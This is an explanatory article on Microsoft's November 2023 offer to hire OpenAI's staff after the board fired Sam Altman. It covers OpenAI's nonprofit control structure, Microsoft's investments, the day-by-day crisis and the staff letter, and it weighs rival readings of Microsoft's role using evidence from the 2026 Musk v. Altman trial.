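# Microsoft's offer to absorb OpenAI's staff in November 2023

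## OpenAI's board, Microsoft and the staff before the crisis

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the directors of its nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and every OpenAI employee, and nearly all of the employees had signed a letter saying they might accept. Microsoft's lawyers had already prepared the papers to bring the staff into a subsidiary, but the directors agreed on 21 November to take Altman back, so the move never took place.

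Much of the evidence about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit mission, and Microsoft of helping them. The case made public hundreds of internal emails, memos and depositions. These documents need to be read with some care because, as the Seattle technology news site GeekWire points out, Musk's side selected the exhibits to support his claims.

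### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Musk, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. According to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal experts and former employees opposing a later restructuring, the founders feared that a firm answerable to shareholders, Google in particular, would build AGI first. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, but the most capable AI systems turned out to be those trained with the most computing power, and by early 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for machines and staff.

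OpenAI raised money through a new kind of company, which it called "capped-profit" (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees joined as limited partners, entitled to a share of the profits up to a ceiling. The nonprofit kept control as general partner, the partner that runs the business. The ceiling for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

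Lawyers rebuilt the partnership as a group of limited liability companies in 2023, but control ran the same way. The nonprofit owned a management company outright, and the management company directed the operating business. (OpenAI abandoned the capped-profit form in October 2025; investors now hold ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.)

Directors of any corporation owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally for someone else's benefit. In a commercial company, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders, who can vote them out. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duty to its charitable purpose. Five months before the board fired him, Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that each director had to act to further the mission, and that the nonprofit's principal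 beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

The board could dismiss Sam Altman without anyone else's approval. It governed the nonprofit, which controlled the company, and the company's investors had no say in who sat on the board. In the Fortune article *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, Confino (2023) quoted Karen Brenner of New York University's business school, who said the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally", and wrote that the board "answers to no one". The second claim is slightly overstated, because the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit has its legal seat, and of California, where it holds its assets, could enforce the directors' duty. But they protect the charitable purpose, so an investor who thought a dismissal had ruined the value of its stake would have found little help there.

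At the start of November 2023 the board had six members. Three were company executives: Altman; Brockman, who also chaired the board; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (OpenAI, 2023). In March 2019 the outsiders had outnumbered the executives five to three. Departures had since left the two groups equal, so the outsiders could no longer win a contested vote without an executive's support.

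None of the three outside directors held equity in OpenAI. The 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman held no equity directly, only a small indirect interest through a fund of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Brockman and Sutskever did have stakes. Brockman, who had put in no money of his own, valued his at nearly $30 billion, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Sutskever put his at roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). Unlike the outside directors, both men stood to lose a good deal in 2023, but these figures don't show how much, because they date from May 2026, when investors valued the whole company at $852 billion.

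The board had wide formal powers, including the authority to remove Altman as chief executive, but it relied largely on him to learn what the company was doing. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Toner and McCauley first learned of it from screenshots on social media. McCauley, in a deposition that GeekWire reports, called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman said that the release was only a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about this launch.

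### Microsoft's three investments

Microsoft was slow to back OpenAI. OpenAI first ran its research on computers rented from Amazon's cloud service, then moved to Microsoft's rival service, Azure, in 2016. A year later, OpenAI wanted thousands of servers for a project on the video game Dota 2. Microsoft refused the request as too expensive, and Google supplied the computing instead. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained in an email that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the processors on which AI models run).

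Then Scott looked closely at how far Google had pulled ahead in training AI models. In June 2019 he and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. They explained in a memo quoted by GeekWire that Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make a programme of its own "time-consuming and risky". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said in his deposition that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, would still have preferred to build in-house. Nadella and Scott prevailed, and Microsoft later invested in OpenAI twice more.

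*Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, discloses some of the terms of the three deals. The regulator blacked out the sum for 2021. Quartz gives it as $2 billion in its report of the trial, and GeekWire as "up to" $2 billion.

| Date | Sum | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft becomes the exclusive cloud supplier, has the sole right to commercialise new technology from the partnership, and may appoint a director of the nonprofit |
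| March 2021 | $2 billion | OpenAI may now commercialise technology too; the companies keep the round private until January 2023 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Microsoft must build a series of supercomputers, which OpenAI must pay for; Microsoft no longer has a right to appoint a director |

Nadella outlined the exchange between the two companies in court testimony summarised by the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI received $13 billion, custom-built supercomputers and cloud services. Microsoft received OpenAI's know-how, the right to place 20 of its own employees at OpenAI, and a licence to sell products built on the technology. The licence excluded AGI and was exclusive except for OpenAI's own rights. Microsoft also received OpenAI's payments for Azure, a share of profits and a return on its investment.

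Microsoft did not receive a seat on OpenAI's board. It had held the right to appoint a director since 2019 but never used it, and the contracts of January 2023 removed that right in the same month that Microsoft made by far its largest investment in OpenAI. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on such deals, described his company's position as "Zero voting rights". Microsoft did have to approve certain steps, such as a merger or a dissolution, but the CMA found that the nonprofit's management company was in charge of strategy and management. The nonprofit also had the power to choose the chief executive.

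The profit cap was supposed to be the other restraint on investors, but Hood doubted that it was much of one. "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", she wrote to Nadella, Scott and other colleagues on 14 July 2019, about a week before the companies announced their first deal. She noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. The 100-fold ceiling did not apply to Microsoft, since later investors had caps of their own, as Fortune (2019) reported. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the company's board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, about seven times the outlay. A footnote included a 20% annual increase beginning in 2025, which GeekWire notes could roughly double the return within four years. Nadella confirmed the figures in court and added that the return could just as easily have been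 zero.

Whether Hood was right about the cap depends on its purpose. An ordinary business would almost never reach a ceiling that high. OpenAI had designed it for a case in which AGI produced orders of magnitude more value than the company owed its investors and staff, and nearly everything would then have gone to the nonprofit. In 2019 that case was far off, and the cap did little to shape what an investor would want from the company in the meantime. A second observation in Hood's email seems more damaging. She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from any capped return, and the cap did not apply to Azure revenue. Even with a lower cap, Microsoft would have had much the same interest in OpenAI growing quickly.

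### Dependence in both directions

By 2023 OpenAI could hardly operate without Microsoft. It trained its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and its contract required it to host all its models and services on Azure. Confino pointed out during the crisis that Microsoft had more leverage than other investors because it could withhold this computing power. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that the goal people at the company mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told her they had to reach it to keep Microsoft investing. The nonprofit's board was free to ignore investors when it chose a chief executive, but the company would still need Microsoft's computers afterward.

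Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI was less visible from outside, and it troubled Nadella well before the crisis. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared the $10 billion investment, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM had built its personal computer around an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier, which ended up with the more valuable business. Musk's lawyer produced the email in court in May 2026. Nadella told the court that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so the investment meant taking scarce machines away from its own AI teams. He called the decision a "one-way door". He said Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", so he had wanted access to OpenAI's intellectual property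 and had wanted his own people to keep learning.

Nadella's 2022 email is better evidence than his 2026 testimony, because he wrote it to colleagues rather than for a jury, and by 2026 he was speaking for a defendant with good reason to stress how much risk it had borne. The two agree, however, and Microsoft's products support them. By 2023 it was selling assistants under the name Copilot that relied on OpenAI's models, and it was building them into Bing, Office and Windows. Microsoft had its own models, including the Turing family and some smaller ones, but Scott had admitted in a 2019 memo that it lacked the people for work at the frontier, and it had since committed its scarce machines to OpenAI's researchers.

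Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI lacked and held a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. But it could not build the next generation of models itself, because the people who knew how to do so worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI's staff was small, though it had grown from about 100 in March 2019 to around 770 by November 2023. Counts from the time differ slightly, with Confino giving roughly 750 and a post on X reproduced by Search Engine Journal (2023) giving 778. Much of the employees' pay was in interests in the for-profit arm, the "startup-like equity" with which OpenAI had set out in 2019 to attract them. They could turn these interests into cash through a tender offer, in which outside investors buy employees' interests at a set price. The value of the interests depended on the company's prospects, and so on decisions by a board that had no duty to protect that value.

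## The firing, the offer and the letter, 17 to 22 November 2023

Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever's vote gave the three outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, a majority. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats and took no part. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove a colleague by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

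### Friday: the dismissal

OpenAI in San Francisco and Microsoft in Redmond, Washington, both keep Pacific time, and the hours given here follow it.

On the evening of Thursday, 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. That night Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon on Friday. The best account of the half hour from noon is a post Brockman put on X the same day. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) reproduces it in full.

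At noon Altman joined a video call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever told Altman that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 p.m. Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and at 12:23 he sent the link. Brockman then learned that he had lost his seat on the board but would keep his job as president, since he was "vital to the company". According to Brockman, OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time, but GeekWire reported that it did so directly after the noon call.

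The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this made it harder for them to do their job, but it gave no example. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, later wrote to staff that the cause was "a breakdown in communication", and he ruled out malfeasance and any problem with OpenAI's finances, business, safety or security. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quotes his leaked memo. By the end of the weekend, the directors had still not given a specific reason for the firing.

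Microsoft knew no more than the staff did. According to GeekWire, Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. "Mira sounded like she had been run over by a truck", Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend. Axios reported at the time that Microsoft had heard one minute before the public. GeekWire's version is probably more reliable because it draws on Microsoft's own emails and on depositions, whereas Axios relied on one unnamed person. Either way, Microsoft had no chance to argue against the decision.

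Nadella was still annoyed in 2026, when he told the jury that a director should have contacted him before the firing because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". He called the board's handling of it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He had asked board members for their reasons, got no clear answers and suspected "jealousies". At 7:31 on the morning of Sunday 19 November 2023, Scott emailed Microsoft's "best understanding" of the reasons to Nadella, Brad Smith and three other colleagues. He started with Sutskever, who he believed had been increasingly at odds with Altman over various issues. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of that email from the court record.

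OpenAI's staff met at 2 p.m. on Friday. Brockman resigned within hours of losing his board seat, although the directors had wanted him to stay at the company. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, resigned the same evening. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three departures besides Brockman's, including Pachocki's, while GeekWire reported the departures of Pachocki and "a handful" of other researchers. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign.

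Nadella's public statement on Friday was about continuity and began with Microsoft's long-term agreement with OpenAI (Microsoft, *Exec posts*, 2023). He later testified that he had been worried about assuring customers that their services would keep running and about OpenAI's employees leaving en masse.

### Saturday: Microsoft RAI Inc.

The details of what Microsoft prepared on Saturday come from *Musk v. Altman*. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents for its account, many of them from the selection that Musk's side filed before the trial. At the trial, OpenAI and Microsoft added their own exhibits. An index of the exhibits on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and AI models, lists the staff letter as a defence exhibit, and both sides submitted the texts that Murati and Nadella exchanged between 17 and 21 November. The record is therefore less one-sided than Musk's first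 selection, but it still consists of what one side or the other wanted the court to see. The witnesses also had interests. Altman was a defendant, Nadella ran Microsoft, which was another, and Sutskever held OpenAI equity worth billions. OpenAI argued that Musk was suing mainly to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI. As with Nadella's 2022 email, the messages written at the time deserve more trust than the testimony.

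At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman asking to talk, while Altman was on a call with the directors who had dismissed him. Nadella was glad to hear they were in contact and asked Altman to ring him afterwards, because he had "one idea".

At 8:25 that evening Nadella sent Altman a detailed message from Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft's lawyers had designed a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence. They had finished the legal work and could file the papers as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office, which registers companies in Microsoft's home state, opened on Monday morning. Smith wrote that Microsoft was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head", and Altman answered "kk".

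Nadella sent that message 32 hours and 25 minutes after the noon call on Friday. Some accounts round this to a day, including Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, which places the message "a day after" the firing. The lawyers needed at most those 32 hours. If the subsidiary was the "one idea" of Saturday morning, they did the work in under 13 hours. That seems likely, though Nadella did not write down what the idea was.

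On Saturday night, Microsoft RAI Inc. existed only as a set of documents. It could not become a registered company before Monday, and GeekWire reports that the papers were ready to file but does not report that Microsoft filed them. The subsidiary also had no money. Smith wrote that once it was registered, Microsoft could "then capitalize the subsidiary and take all the other steps needed to operationalize this".

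For the subsidiary to carry on OpenAI's work, "all the other steps" would have had to include employment contracts for as many as 770 people, office space, and access to machines for training and running models. GeekWire mentions no contracts, premises or equipment in its account of the plan. Microsoft had considered the cost, and Nadella later confirmed an estimate of roughly $25 billion for taking on the whole team. Microsoft also already owned data centres and offices, so the missing items were within its reach. But a company can draft incorporation papers in an afternoon, so the speed of that step is weak evidence of how quickly the rest would have followed.

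Smith also wrote that the plan was to "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and on Saturday night Altman was still trying to get his old job back.

### Sunday: Shear and the announcement

Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating with the board, and on Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters. The company's remaining executives were pressing for his reinstatement and had proposed that the directors resign in favour of a new board. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were also working for his return, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times report with additions from Bloomberg.

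The directors refused. On Sunday night they chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Murati, who had held the post for two days. An approach to the rival laboratory Anthropic about a possible merger failed. Sutskever told the staff that Altman would definitely not return as chief executive, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*.

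Toner announced Shear's appointment to the whole company on OpenAI's internal Slack. The hour is uncertain. The exhibit index gives it as 1:42 a.m. on Monday in Universal Time, which is 5:42 p.m. on Sunday in California, but it also describes the message as sent late on Sunday night.

Nadella responded on X that night, writing that Microsoft looked forward to getting to know Shear and OpenAI's new leadership, and that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new advanced AI research team. Microsoft dates the post to 19 November. The Guardian dated the announcement 20 November, probably because it was already Monday morning in London.

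The same post thus committed Microsoft to working with the board's new chief executive and to employing the man he had replaced. In his deposition, Nadella called the hiring "definitely not my preferred thing". He said the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for Microsoft's competitors. At the trial he added that Microsoft had "wanted to hang on to the band", and that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding their own company or working for Google or Musk.

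Nadella's post was narrower than the offer people remember. He named Altman and Brockman and mentioned unspecified colleagues, but did not say Microsoft would hire anyone from OpenAI who asked. The Irish Times reported that Microsoft had committed on Sunday to taking any OpenAI staff who chose to join, and the letter the staff sent the next day included the same promise. Nadella posted hours before Microsoft could have registered its new subsidiary, but he wrote of a "team", which Microsoft could set up without any filing.

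### Monday: the letter

The staff letter reached the board on Monday morning, 20 November. Its full text is in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

Most of the letter concerns the board's conduct. The employees wrote that the way in which the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had undermined both the mission and the company. They complained that OpenAI's executives had asked many times for the facts behind the allegations and had never received written evidence, and they accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith. They objected to the replacement of Murati within two days. They also reported that the directors had told the executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". (A board whose duty ran to a charitable purpose could coherently believe that. To people who took much of their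 pay in the company's equity it must have sounded rather different.)

The employees then demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman get their jobs back. They suggested appointing Bret Taylor, a former executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board.

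The letter's threat was less definite than the headlines. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary". Two sentences later they wrote, "We will take this step imminently", unless the board met their demands. The "will" sounds like a firm commitment, but it refers to a step they had just said they might choose to take. If the board refused, an employee who had signed could stay at OpenAI or join a different firm without breaking any very definite promise. Much of the press dropped the "may". For instance, Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that about 500 employees had said they *would* resign.

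The sentence between those two made the threat credible. In it, the signatories wrote that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees" should they choose to join. Microsoft's announcement had covered two executives and some colleagues, but this assurance gave the entire company an alternative employer. The signatories did not name the person at Microsoft who had given the assurance, and they mentioned no salary, equity, start date or written contract. The registration papers for the company they would join would be filed that morning at the earliest.

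Sutskever also signed. On Friday he had told Altman that he was fired, and on Sunday he had told the staff that Altman would not return. Staff pressed him all weekend to change his position, according to the Irish Times. On Monday he wrote on X that he deeply regretted his participation in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. The four directors who had backed the firing were now split three to one. Because the letter called on every current director to resign, Sutskever was in effect calling for his own resignation, though he did not say publicly that he would go.

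The number of signatures grew quickly, so the reported totals depend on when each outlet counted. Wired published the letter with 490 names, according to Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The journalist Kara Swisher posted a count of 505. By 2:33 p.m. Eastern time, Engadget had updated its story to more than 700. About an hour later, *700 of OpenAI's 770 Employees Threaten to Quit* (Quinn, 2023) relayed a similar figure that The New York Times had from its own sources. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times.

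| Monday 20 November (Pacific time) | Signatures | Total staff, as reported | Where the count appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, first publication | 490 | over 700 | Slashdot, Neowin |
| Morning | 505 | 700 | Engadget |
| By 11:33 a.m. | more than 700 | about 770 | Engadget |
| By 12:41 p.m. | more than 700 | 770 | Quinn |
| End of the day | 747 | 770 | Irish Times |

Some of the differences between reports come from the staff total used or from who was counted, not from timing. Swisher reported 505 signatures from a staff of 700, or 72%, but the same number is 66% of the more usual total of 770. Reuters counted Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap separately from its "about 500". Old figures also stayed in use after better ones were available. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) was still giving "at least 725" on Tuesday. Wired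 updated its article during the day. The first version had 490, while *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023), a reprint of the later version, has more than 730. Maginative gives more than 737. These numbers are consistent with a single count that rose over time.

More than 200 people signed between the first reports and late morning in California. They signed after most of their colleagues had, which put them in a different position from the first 490, but the total counts both groups together. The letter also did not record how likely each signer was to leave.

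The directors held out as the signatures accumulated. The Irish Times cites a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations as saying that the directors were prepared to test whether the employees would really quit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Shear promised to investigate Altman's firing. That afternoon, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, called on Shear to step down. Several venture investors were looking for legal ways to compel the board to act, and one person at a fund told the newspaper that a lawsuit could come as early as Tuesday, but did not say what kind.

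Competitors tried to recruit OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, invited its researchers to send him their CVs and offered to match their pay. Mustafa Suleyman, then running the start-up Inflection, wrote "Come run with us!" Some of OpenAI's customers asked Anthropic and Cohere, another AI company, about switching.

In television interviews on Monday, Nadella could not say who would be OpenAI's chief executive on Tuesday morning. He said he would back Altman whether Altman returned to OpenAI or joined Microsoft, and that Microsoft would benefit either way. He also said Altman could keep his several side ventures while working at Microsoft, adding, "We'll work through the governance aspects of it". Engadget noted the same day that the move might not be final, since Altman and Brockman could still return to OpenAI if the board stepped aside.

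Late on Monday, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told employees in a memo that "intense discussions" were under way to unify the company. The two sides would speak again on Tuesday morning "when everyone's had a little more sleep".

### Tuesday: the settlement

On Tuesday morning, 21 November, Altman texted Nadella and Scott that he had a "positive update, ish". Shear was talking to the remaining directors, and Altman later described the prospects for a new board of five as "reasonably positive". He asked the Microsoft executives about possible members, and they approved of some and objected to others.

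The five-member board did not come about that day. Altman instead proposed a board of three: Taylor; Larry Summers, a former U.S. Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only old director who would stay. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the firing. Smith thought Summers too "mercurial" and the arrangement too risky, according to an unredacted version of the texts that GeekWire published during the trial. Altman wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

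The timing of this exchange is unclear. GeekWire places the three-person plan "by evening" but gives 2:38 p.m. as the time of a later text in which Altman thanked the Microsoft executives for their "partnership and trust". Either one of these times is wrong or they are in different time zones.

OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday. By then it was Wednesday, 22 November, on the East Coast and in Europe, and many accounts use that date. Nadella welcomed the new board as a "first essential step" towards more stable and better-informed governance.

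The staff got most of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back about two days after Microsoft announced that it was hiring them, though neither regained his seat as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed, even though the staff had demanded that every director go. The staff had suggested Taylor and Hurd as new directors, but only Taylor joined.

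## How participants and critics read the episode

Analysts, witnesses and lawyers disagree about how to describe Microsoft's offer. Some say Microsoft came close to acquiring OpenAI without buying it. Others think the offer mattered mainly as a way to get Altman reinstated. Musk's lawyers call it an investor's takeover of a charity's board, while Microsoft and OpenAI call it the rescue of a company about to collapse.

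### A near-acquisition

By Monday, 20 November 2023, some analysts were already treating the move of most of OpenAI's staff to a Microsoft subsidiary, where they would continue their work, as nearly complete. The business analyst Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* that Microsoft had arguably "just acquired OpenAI for $0". Patel and Nishball (2023) went further in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, published in the chip and computing newsletter SemiAnalysis, and described a "mass exodus" as already under way.

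Put together, their case has four premises:

1. Microsoft could match the staff's pay. OpenAI had been about to hold a tender offer at a valuation above $80 billion, and Patel and Nishball put the stakes of key employees at more than $10 million each. They expected the firing to kill the sale, and Microsoft to replace the lost stakes with its own shares.
2. Microsoft had a licence to the technology. Thompson described it as perpetual and as covering everything short of AGI, including source code and model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, without which nobody can run it).
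3. Microsoft had the computers. Patel and Nishball thought it could divert to the new team much of the hardware it had planned to give OpenAI.
4. The staff were ready to leave.

Thompson's only question had been whether Microsoft would have the talent to use what it had licensed from OpenAI, and he now thought a good portion of that talent would probably join Microsoft. If he was right, Microsoft did not absorb those employees only because the board backed down on Tuesday.

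Patel and Nishball did see a gap in the second premise. They did not know whether the new team could freely use the data and code OpenAI had used to train its models. With that material, the team could start almost exactly where it had left off, but without it they estimated a delay of four to six months, compared with more than a year for an independent start-up. They also disagreed that people used to a start-up would refuse to work for Microsoft. Nadella had publicly welcomed Altman as chief executive of the new group and promised the kind of independence that Microsoft had given GitHub, LinkedIn and the games studio Mojang.

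Documents and testimony from 2026 support this argument by showing that Microsoft had estimated the cost of the move. GeekWire reported that the estimate of roughly $25 billion covered the employees' pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion. Both figures may be right, since one is an estimate and the other a ceiling. Either is about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, so Thompson's price of $0 was far too low. But his main point still holds, because $25 billion would have been cheap for the core of a company worth more than $80 billion.

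The fourth premise had the least evidence. On Monday the analysts had seen the resignations of a few senior people, many public messages of support for Altman, and a letter whose signatories said they "may" leave.

### A lever for Altman's return

Nearly everyone who might have carried out the absorption preferred another outcome. The staff letter made moving to Microsoft conditional on the board's refusal to reinstate Altman. Nadella called the hiring "definitely not my preferred thing". California Insider reports that Altman testified he could have made a lot of money and had a "much easier life" at Microsoft, but returned to OpenAI because he cared about the mission. His status as a Microsoft employee was also in doubt, judging by the headline of BGR's *Satya Nadella Doesn't Know If Sam Altman Actually Works For Microsoft*.

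These preferences suggest that the offer gave employees leverage even though nobody took it up. In a negotiation, a party's outside option is what it gets if talks fail, and a better one strengthens its position even if it would much rather reach a deal. Before Sunday night, OpenAI's employees could stay under a leader they had not chosen or resign and find jobs separately. Nadella gave them a third choice, in which they would keep their colleagues, their pay and perhaps their research. For the offer to influence the directors, they only had to think the staff's departure likely enough to be worth avoiding.

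The former director Helen Toner gave a similar account in court. She said Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

Toner was describing an effect that Nadella may or may not have intended. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. The Indian Express contrasts this with McCauley's recollection that Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been". Both can be true, because Nadella could have told the directors he wanted Altman back without demanding it. The two statements don't establish whether he intended the offer as pressure, or made it because he feared losing the staff and then found that it also worked as pressure.

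Microsoft's preparations don't show whether the offer was a near-acquisition or a source of leverage. A company would draft incorporation papers and estimate the cost of hiring 770 people whether it meant to hire them or only wanted others to believe it would.

### An investor overriding a charity

Musk's lawyers begin by contrasting Nadella's duty with that of OpenAI's directors, who owed theirs to the charitable mission. According to Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff, Nadella confirmed on the stand that he had a duty to maximise Microsoft's profit and that he had personally vetted the nonprofit's new directors. Toberoff told reporters that a giant for-profit corporation was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit".

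The argument is that an investor without a vote obtained, in five days, a result that OpenAI's structure was supposed to keep it from obtaining. The contracts gave Microsoft no say in who ran OpenAI, and the board used its power to choose the chief executive. Microsoft then offered the whole staff jobs, which made the board's choice very hard to maintain. Fortune (2023) reported that on the Monday, Nadella told Bloomberg that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes". In Tuesday's texts about a new board, he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. GeekWire called Microsoft's role "closer to a shadow veto".

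Musk goes further, alleging that Microsoft "methodically entrenched itself" in OpenAI and helped to engineer a "coup" against the board. On the stand he asked whether anyone really wanted Microsoft "controlling digital superintelligence" (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* argues that Microsoft invested to survive, not because it believed in the mission. Nadella told the jury that his company's responsibility was to its shareholders and that he had wanted to protect the investment (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). His testimony supports a commercial motive, but such a motive does not show that Microsoft overrode anyone.

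Toner's testimony is stronger evidence than the talk of a coup. Luciano-Adams reports that she testified the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She did not claim that Microsoft gave the directors orders, and she accepted that OpenAI technically had a say in who joined the board. In her account, the directors still made the decision, but Microsoft had changed the consequences of each option. Toner held no equity in OpenAI and had no financial reason to favour Musk, though she had her own decision to defend.

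Nadella answered that Altman had started the conversation about directors and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's views. The American Bazaar reports that when asked what Microsoft could have done in that case, he replied "None". It adds that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people, none of whom was among the first new directors. That is a fair point about Microsoft's nominees, but it does not answer the complaint about its objections, since neither Greene nor Gordon joined the new board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had proposed, became a director in March 2024.

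It is possible to accept most of these facts without blaming Microsoft. Thompson thought that the board was doing its job when it fired Altman, because it had no duty to make money, and that it lost because it had no capital and therefore no leverage. He concluded that a nonprofit was the wrong structure for a company like OpenAI. Musk's lawyers argued instead that Microsoft had helped to betray the OpenAI nonprofit.

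The court did not choose between these readings. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely, Fortune (2026) reported. Even a verdict on that question would have had limited bearing here, because it would have depended on whether Microsoft knew of a breach of trust and substantially assisted it, and a company can overpower a board without doing either.

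### A rescue

William Savitt, who represented OpenAI at the trial, argued in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that some nonprofit missions need more money than donations can supply, and that AI is a textbook case. On this view, OpenAI could not have pursued its mission without a for-profit investor. Russell Cohen, the lawyer for co-defendant Microsoft, called his client "a responsible partner".

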